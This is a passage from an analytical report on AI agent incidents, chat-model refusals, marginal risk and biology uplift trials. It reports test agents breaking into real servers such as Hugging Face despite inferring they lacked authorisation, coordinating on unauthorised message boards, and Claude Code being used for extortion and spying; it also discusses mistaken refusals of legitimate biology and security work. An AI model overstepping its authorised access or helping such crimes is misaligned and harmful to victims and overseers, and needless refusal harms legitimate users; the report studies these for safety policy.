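The strongest reason to hold the models partly responsible is that other models behaved better under similar conditions. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and declined to join the attack, which one of them called "clearly unethical". Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised where it was, although it had already broken in. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's three models faced different scenarios, and the five models with clean records in AISI's tests averaged fewer than nine runs each. With so few runs, a model that overstepped in one run out of twenty would more likely than not have a clean record.

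But the test designers could have prevented most of this without changing the models. An agent without internet access can't attack Hugging Face. All three bodies have since promised tighter isolation or network controls and closer monitoring, which fits Li and Zhao's case for least privilege. The incidents fit less well with their claim that a model can't tell from text alone whether an action is authorised. Several of the agents inferred from context that their actions probably weren't authorised but took them anyway, so more information about permissions might not have stopped them.

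### Agents working for criminals

In the crimes that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the agents did roughly what their users wanted. The company's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped find targets, collect credentials and get into networks. It then analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much each victim might pay, and wrote the ransom notes, some of which demanded more than $500,000.

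Three months later Anthropic reported a spying campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude's output sometimes included credentials that didn't work or described public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check it.

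These cases had at least as many victims as the accidents of 2026. They support the view that agents are more dangerous than chat models, since a chat model could have written the ransom notes but couldn't have broken into the networks. But they give no reason to think that misuse matters less than misalignment.

Refusal can also prevent much more harm when the model is an agent. If Claude had turned down the extortion job at the start, the criminal would have had to find another model or more skilled accomplices. The plan might still have gone ahead, but there could have been fewer victims, because one person was using Claude to do the work of a team. However, Claude did the job even though its developers had already trained it to refuse such work. In the spying case, the operators misled Claude about who they were and hid the purpose of their requests. An agent doing a small piece of a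 large job may not recognise the crime. Anthropic discovered both operations by monitoring accounts and then banned those accounts, but some of the harm had already happened.

In the 2026 tests, the assignment was to break into servers, so refusing at the start would have prevented the tests along with the accidents. OpenAI had reduced its models' tendency to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure their full ability. A classifier that blocks hacking requests might have stopped the agent from attacking any server, but it would not have helped distinguish a practice server from a real one.

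Refusing would have been useful halfway through the task, when the agent saw that its target belonged to someone else. A few agents did refuse at that stage, though it isn't clear whether this was due to training in conversation, other training or chance. OpenAI later tested the effect of its ordinary product settings. It found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt (the product's standing instructions to the model) and the software around it. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. If so, measures that developers built for their public products, including chat, would have prevented a good deal of agent harm. Neither company has shown how well these measures would work against an agent trying to get around them.

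### The European Commission's questions

The accidents happened just as European regulators were gaining the power to act on them. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, and the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks. It also lists chemical and biological incidents and harmful manipulation, so the law isn't limited to harm done by agents.

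On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information to dozens of companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

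The Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The main legal doubt is whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption does cover them, the law would be weakest inside laboratories that run powerful models with the safeguards off, which is where these incidents occurred.

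### How often does this happen?

These disclosures don't establish how often agents cause harm. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. Much of the gap comes from what each body counted. All of AISI's agents had internet access, but Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained it and doesn't say in how many Claude did. AISI also counted failed attempts, such as the rejected code.

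The rate is uncertain even for one model in one test. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%. The usual 95% interval, about 11% to 35%, is valid only for independent runs. These runs weren't independent, because some agents built on accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. OpenAI's 700 attackers were even less independent, since they shared a message board and copied each other.

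These figures are probably far too high for ordinary use. The agents were told to hack, were given very hard tasks, and had fewer safeguards than any customer's agent would have. An agent that books travel rarely has a reason to break into anything. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. The models have also changed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's successor no longer oversteps on OpenAI's own test.

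There have probably been more incidents than are known. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to look. Other developers may not have looked, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet if they find something. Outside investigators could uncover such incidents if they had enough access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. However, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and were still attacking the company's own systems on 19 July.

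## How a text answer can help someone do harm, and what refusing prevents

A chat model can't break into a server or buy a chemical. Its answers can cause that kind of harm only if a person acts on them. How much harm a refusal prevents therefore depends on what the answer would have added to what the person could already do.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) tries to classify the ways knowledge can be dangerous. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can do harm too, but he sets it aside. The difference between true and false information matters with a chat model because a confident wrong answer may waste months of an attacker's time.

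Several of Bostrom's types of information hazard apply to chat models. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility. Even if the facts are already public, this helps an attacker by narrowing the search through countless ways to do harm. Any of these can create an enemy hazard, the danger that an opponent grows stronger by learning something.

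Bostrom notes that clumsy censorship often backfires, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An attacker could likewise take a model's refusal as a sign that their idea is promising. The effect is probably smaller than with a banned book, since a refusal reaches one person in private. Models also refuse many harmless questions, so a refusal is weak evidence that an idea would work.

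Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms information can cause and explains why repeating a public fact might add to a danger. It doesn't estimate how common such harms are or whether they outweigh the benefits of open information.

### From a question to a harm

A chat can lead to harm only if someone wants to do harm and decides to ask for help. The model can then pick out the few relevant facts or the most promising approach from thousands of pages, explain the material at whatever level the person needs, and help correct a failed attempt by working out what went wrong.

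Of the kinds of help a text answer can give, correcting someone's mistakes is the least like what a library offers. Someone whose bread keeps collapsing can find a hundred good recipes online, but they are all written for bakers who follow the instructions. A friend who bakes would ask how the dough looked after an hour and find the mistake. A chat model can do the same, at any time of day, for someone who couldn't ask an expert without arousing suspicion.

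After that, the person still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A model can describe a laboratory technique, but people learn it largely by practice. Finally, they have to carry out the plan without anyone stopping them.

How much these later steps protect us depends on the harm. A fraudster who wants to send a convincing fake bank email needs little beyond the text and a list of addresses, so a refusal withholds most of what they need. Text is a small part of the work of making a biological weapon, so a refusal does less to stop someone from making one, although the weapon could do far more damage.

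Some invented numbers show why the later steps matter. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a workable plan, a 5% chance of then getting it to work, and a 10% chance of carrying it out undisturbed. The chance of success is

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If a model raises the chance of having a workable plan from 20% to 30%, the overall chance of success rises 1.5-fold. A model that helped only with the plan could raise the overall chance at most fivefold, by making a workable plan certain. If the model that gave the 1.5-fold increase also corrected the person's mistakes, and this doubled the chance of getting the plan to work, the overall chance would triple. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether a model only supplies information or also replaces some of the skill.

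### The objection from marginal risk

The main argument against chat safeguards is that they withhold information anyone can already find on the internet or have an open-weight model explain. The relevant measure is therefore marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with what people could already do without it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made this idea central to the debate over open-weight models. They ask anyone who warns of a danger to work through six steps:

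1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that already exists.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence that the model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The third step is easy to forget. For example, a spam filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.

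Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. They also pointed out that accurate information from a model about dangerous pathogens may also be public, and that access to information may not be a major barrier to an attack.

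Comparing models with existing tools is good practice, but most evaluations still don't do it systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A finding of low marginal risk can also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

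Comparing each model only with the last one can also hide growing risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario, in which each release adds only a little risk but the total becomes unacceptable. If every new model raised the risk by 5%, fifteen releases would double it, but each comparison would show only a 5% increase. The report's solution is to set a limit on tolerable risk first and measure each model against it.

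The choice of baseline can also become circular. A company with a closed model can defend a dangerous answer by pointing to open models that give it too, while the developer of an open model can defend a release by pointing to what closed models already do. Each may be right that its own model adds little risk, yet the two models together may have made an attack much easier than it was before either existed.

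A tailored explanation can give someone more help than a search result, even if all the facts are on the internet. It can select the relevant facts, which creates the risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. It can also explain why a particular person's attempt failed, which no web page does.

This reply is right, but it only shows that a model could add something. An expert may not need the help, and a complete beginner may fail even with it, so the effect is likely to be largest for people in between. Researchers can measure the effect by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how they do. They have run such trials for biology, and the results have changed as the models have improved.

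### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a serious attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Without models, there would be an average of one successful attack a year. If help from a model multiplies each person's chance by 1.5, there would be 0.5 more. Safeguards that stop 80% of this help would prevent 0.4 successful attacks a year if nobody could find help elsewhere, but 0.2, or one every five years, if half of the people they stop found equally good help elsewhere.

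In general,

attacks averted = N × p × (m − 1) × s × (1 − e),

where *N* is the number of people who try, *p* is their chance of success without a model, *m* is the factor by which help multiplies it, *s* is the share of the help that safeguards stop, and *e* is the share of stopped people who find the help elsewhere.

The argument about whether chat safeguards matter is mostly about *m*, and the existence of open-weight models adds a dispute about *e*. Someone who stresses that the facts are public thinks *m* is barely above one. Someone who stresses that open models answer anyway thinks *e* is close to one. The other numbers can stay as they were:

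| View | Help multiplies success by (*m*) | Find it elsewhere (*e*) | Attacks averted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 50% | 0.2 |
| The facts are public | 1.05 | 50% | 0.02 |
| Open models answer anyway | 1.5 | 95% | 0.02 |
| Both of these | 1.05 | 95% | 0.002 |
| Tailored help matters a lot | 3 | 50% | 0.8 |
| Tailored help matters and is hard to replace | 3 | 20% | 1.28 |

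The most and least favourable rows differ by a factor of 640, even though every row assumes the same number of attackers and equally effective safeguards. Those two values are also unknown.

Even 0.2 attacks averted a year may be too high an estimate for the original inputs, because the example treats all attackers as equally likely to succeed. People who look elsewhere after a refusal are probably more determined and capable than those who give up. If they accounted for 80% of the likely successes among the people stopped, the safeguards would avert only 0.08 attacks a year.

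The formula gives the number of attacks averted but leaves out their size. Averting 0.2 attacks a year saves one life a year if each attack would have killed five people, and 2,000 if each would have killed 10,000. This is why developers concentrate their strictest filters on weapons that could kill very many people. For the same reason, a small *m* isn't enough to dismiss a safeguard against a pandemic, though it might be enough to dismiss one against shoplifting advice.

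### Do attackers ask, and do models refuse?

Some attackers consult chatbots. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier had used ChatGPT while planning an explosion outside a hotel, which injured seven people. An FBI statement filed in a California court says that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also consulted an AI chat program. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes the arrest of a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police say they caught the case in time and allege that he used AI in the planning.

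The evidence about the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, is harder to judge. AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that American prosecutors wrote to AI companies on 3 December urging stronger safeguards, after AI chats were linked to a mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in the United States. But the most detailed account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats is a magazine article that doesn't describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026).

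None of these cases shows that the attacker needed the model. People who plan attacks also use search engines and maps. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given only information that was already public and had warned against illegal activity. This is the marginal-risk objection applied to a single crime, and it may well be correct.

The cases give some evidence about *e*. The Las Vegas attacker used the most popular chatbot in the world, although open-weight models were available. If would-be attackers tend to use whatever is on their phone, they may not switch to a less convenient alternative if it refuses. But we should expect to hear mainly about people who used a company's chatbot, since the company keeps records that police can obtain. Someone who ran a model on their own computer and wiped the disk wouldn't appear in the statistics.

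Mainstream models also don't refuse reliably. Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. A successful attempt shows that safeguards can fail but not how often, and the help may have been no better than what a library offers. Still, anyone who relies on chat safeguards to stop 80% of dangerous help, the rate assumed in the example, needs evidence that they do.

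### How long does a closed model keep its advantage?

Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can no longer enforce refusals, filters or account bans. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. So refusals by closed models can keep an ability scarce only until open models have it too.

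Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time since the first publicly available closed model matched the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 3 December 2026, that gap was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but those don't matter to an attacker who can't use them.

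The gap in hacking ability is longer, at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. One long test run cost about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who gives up on a closed model can therefore switch to a somewhat weaker open one without paying more.

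Much of this testing looks at models carrying out tasks, so it is an imperfect measure of how well they explain things. AISI also warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

The value of closed models' lead of some months over open ones depends on when a model first becomes good enough to help with a particular harm. Open models have been able to write fluent scam emails for years, so a closed model's refusal only inconveniences a scammer, who can use an open model instead. When an ability first appears in this month's best closed model, a refusal can prevent more, because for a while nobody can get that help elsewhere.

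*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, gives an example. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. By September, GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and in simulated tests its safeguards failed against simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

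The restriction on Mythos Preview gave defenders about five extra months. That much time is useful in computer security, where a company can repair a flaw before attackers find it. It helps less against threats that take years to prepare for, which may include many biological ones.

The published gaps also apply only if an attacker can run the best open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Most people would have to use a hosting service, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that hosts know which models their customers run and could do some monitoring. Smaller models are easier to hide, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best ones by a year or less. So someone who wants both privacy and the newest abilities may have to wait longer than three months.

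### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model can also leave dangerous knowledge out of it. Unlike a refusal, this safeguard remains after people download the model, unless someone adds the knowledge back.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the models solved these shares of the tasks:

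| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. That loss in performance is real but small compared with the improvement since Kimi K3. A model that is much better at programming in general will also be better at attacking programs, no matter what its developer leaves out.

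The removal looks better in terms of marginal risk. Moonshot said it didn't want to extend what freely available models can do. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model by almost five points without the removal, but it now scores lower, so an attacker choosing by this test would do better to download DeepSeek's. Moonshot therefore met its goal on this test, but only because DeepSeek had released a more dangerous model.

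### The cost of refusing

Refusals also keep answers from people with good reasons to ask. A badly designed safeguard can do this on a large scale, as Li and Zhao's tests of injection defences showed.

The best filters are much more precise. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons raised refusals of its ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, for an improved version.

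A mistaken refusal rate of 0.05% barely affects most people, but the refusals aren't spread evenly. If biology made up 1% of the traffic and all the mistakes happened there, one biology question in 20 would be refused by mistake. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models for reading the literature, writing and coding almost as much as they acknowledge using specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. A virologist who relies on a language model may therefore run into mistaken refusals every working day.

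The earlier example can also include mistaken refusals, again with invented numbers. If biologists ask a million legitimate questions a year and the model refuses one in 20, it mistakenly refuses 50,000 questions while averting 0.2 attacks, which is 250,000 mistaken refusals for each attack averted. If each refusal wastes ten minutes, averting one attack uses up about 42,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of one person's full-time work. That loss seems well justified if it prevents an attack that would kill dozens of people, but far too large if it only prevents a broken window.

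Refusals may prevent some work entirely, as well as delay it. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulated how people behave online, including their toxic speech. The researchers used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output they were studying.

Security workers have a worse problem than biologists, because attackers and defenders often need the same answer. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may want to exploit it or repair it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that this makes it hard for a company to say which requests are misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks that AISI set it, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does. Defenders routinely reverse-engineer malicious software to understand it.

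Open-weight models make refusals less effective at preventing harm, but also less of a burden on legitimate users. A biologist who is refused can turn to another model, just as an attacker can, and may lose only a few minutes. Refusals on the newest abilities prevent the most harm, but they are also the hardest for legitimate users to get around.

Companies can avoid some of this trade-off by checking who is asking. Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders instead of refusing everyone. But such checks favour organisations a company already knows. A large software firm may get the strongest model, while a student or the only IT worker at a small hospital is still refused.

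## Trials of how much chat models help people with biology

To study how much chat models could help someone build a biological weapon, researchers can give volunteers harmless tasks that need similar skills and compare how well they do with and without a model. The improvement with a model is called uplift, and several groups have tried to measure it since 2024. These trials can't directly measure *m*, the factor by which a model's help multiplies an attacker's chance of success, because researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon.

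### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials use a design from medicine. Researchers randomly assign people to use either a chat model and the internet or the internet alone. If people chose their own group, the more motivated ones might pick the model, and researchers could mistake the effect of that motivation for uplift. The internet-only group is the baseline for measuring marginal risk. Keeping AI out of that group takes some work, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

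The researchers should also commit to a main outcome before they see any data. They usually judge the result by its P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect. By convention, a result is significant when P is below 0.05. A team that tested twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless model would have a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference, and could present that as its main result if it hadn't named an outcome in advance.

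Researchers also choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Switching them off shows how much the model could help if its refusals and filters failed, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to have them. If the safeguards stay on and the model helps participants little, it could be because the model lacked the relevant information or because it refused to help.

In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research institute, asked 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, to plan a hypothetical biological attack with or without a chat model. The plans differed little in quality, but the participants used public models and had trouble with refusals. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about creating a biological threat, using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. The model raised accuracy on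 a ten-point scale by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Those early studies tested only written answers. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a trial in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it.

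Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers. Both groups had taken a four-hour course in using language models. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which the team had registered beforehand, was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), against five without (6.6%), and P was 0.759. Active Site also published the success rates for each task:

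| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The widest gap is in growing cells, but it wasn't significant among everyone the researchers randomised (P = 0.059), although some summaries of the trial say it was. P fell to 0.025 only when Hong and colleagues restricted the comparison to the 128 people who kept attending, among whom 80% of those with models succeeded and 63% of those without. Dropping people after random assignment is risky, because those who stay may differ between the groups in ways that have nothing to do with the model. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement. Tests that also allowed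 for the model making people worse would give P values roughly twice as large. Still, the group with models succeeded about six days sooner (P = 0.02), so the models probably helped somewhat with this task.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

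People with models also tended to get further before failing. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher among people with models than among those without. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones too, so a few good participants can change the outcome of many comparisons.

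### What forecasters expected and what the result rules out

Before anyone knew the outcome, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict it. They surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column here divides each group's median forecast with models by its median forecast without:

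| Group | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly expected too much of the novices. If 27% of people with models could finish the core tasks, about 21 of the 77 would have done so, and four or fewer successes would be almost impossible. The trial is much weaker evidence against the ratios they predicted, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates, 0.24 to 2.62, includes every ratio in the table. The virologists made the least accurate predictions of the success rates, but they predicted the smallest relative uplift, and it was close to the pooled estimate of 1.4.

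The low success rates also made the trial less sensitive than its designers intended. They had planned for 19% of the internet-only group to finish. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The pooled interval excludes the value of 3 for *m* in the earlier invented example, but includes both 1.05 and 1.5. The result also applies only to novices doing separate laboratory tasks with mid-2025 models. The participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed. An attacker would have to find both, and a model might help more or less with that than with the laboratory tasks.

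After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it, and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would estimate if a later trial found 25% success with models and 5% without. The median was then 0.7%, only about double the original 0.3%, despite the fivefold uplift in the laboratory. This seems reasonable, since the question included accidental leaks and an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

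### Much larger effects at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found far more uplift in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The team had experts' scores for four of the sets, and on three of those, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

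The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten people gave all the written and multiple-choice answers, working with and without models in a fixed alternating pattern. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate what they could do with more time. Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above one, and only a serious flaw could produce an effect this large if the models didn't help.

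The models in this study kept their safeguards, yet 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). Some participants had experience testing language models, which may have helped. The result suggests that an attacker could get a lot of background knowledge from a commercial chat model without triggering any filter, so the 80% effectiveness assumed in the earlier example may be too high for this kind of help. It doesn't show that developers' narrower filters against weapons failed, because developers don't try to block biology in general.

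A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States fell between the two larger studies. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a routine three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, which should bring the totals to four and two, but the paper gives the total for the group without ChatGPT as three. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot is more useful for planning later trials than for estimating uplift.

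### Why the laboratory results are weaker

The intervals from the two larger studies barely miss overlapping, since one ends at 2.62 and the other starts at 2.63. The studies measured different things, but small samples alone probably don't explain the gap between their results. The age of the models doesn't explain it either, because both studies used models of much the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

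The most likely reason is that laboratory work takes skills that are hard to learn from text. A chat model can describe healthy cells, but a video shows them, and both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. A model also has no view of the bench unless someone provides one. While designing the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT kept getting instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The model they eventually used didn't seem to have this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

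Novices also have trouble spotting a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues found in the chat logs that models often gave Active Site's participants wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to choose. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have caught the errors. A wrong answer could waste days in the laboratory, whereas it affected only one question in the computer-based study.

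Some of the shortfall comes from how people used the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices were ignoring or spoiling good answers. In the laboratory, 40% of people with models never uploaded a photograph to them. Training people to use the models better might therefore increase uplift. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so telling novices to ask more questions might not help.

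The age of the models matters more when applying either study to the present. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, writes in an essay for METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The paper appeared in February 2026, and developers have since released several more generations. Righetti suggests running trials of this kind about twice a year. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year, and he thinks finding such people is the harder part.

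### Trials with trained biologists

Most newer evidence comes from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. The company's trials are small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without help from a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, listed no such trial for six other developers, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

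In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory plan for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work:

| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
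| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan, though, and the average number of failures was far from the 1.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for notable ability. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, but that may only be noise, since the groups had ten people each. The agent did about as well on its own as the biologists did with the model. For this task, then, the danger came from the model's knowledge, and running it as an agent added little.

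Two months later, Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise about protecting a crop from disease. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5, six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the non-specialists' teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams spent 16 hours on plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

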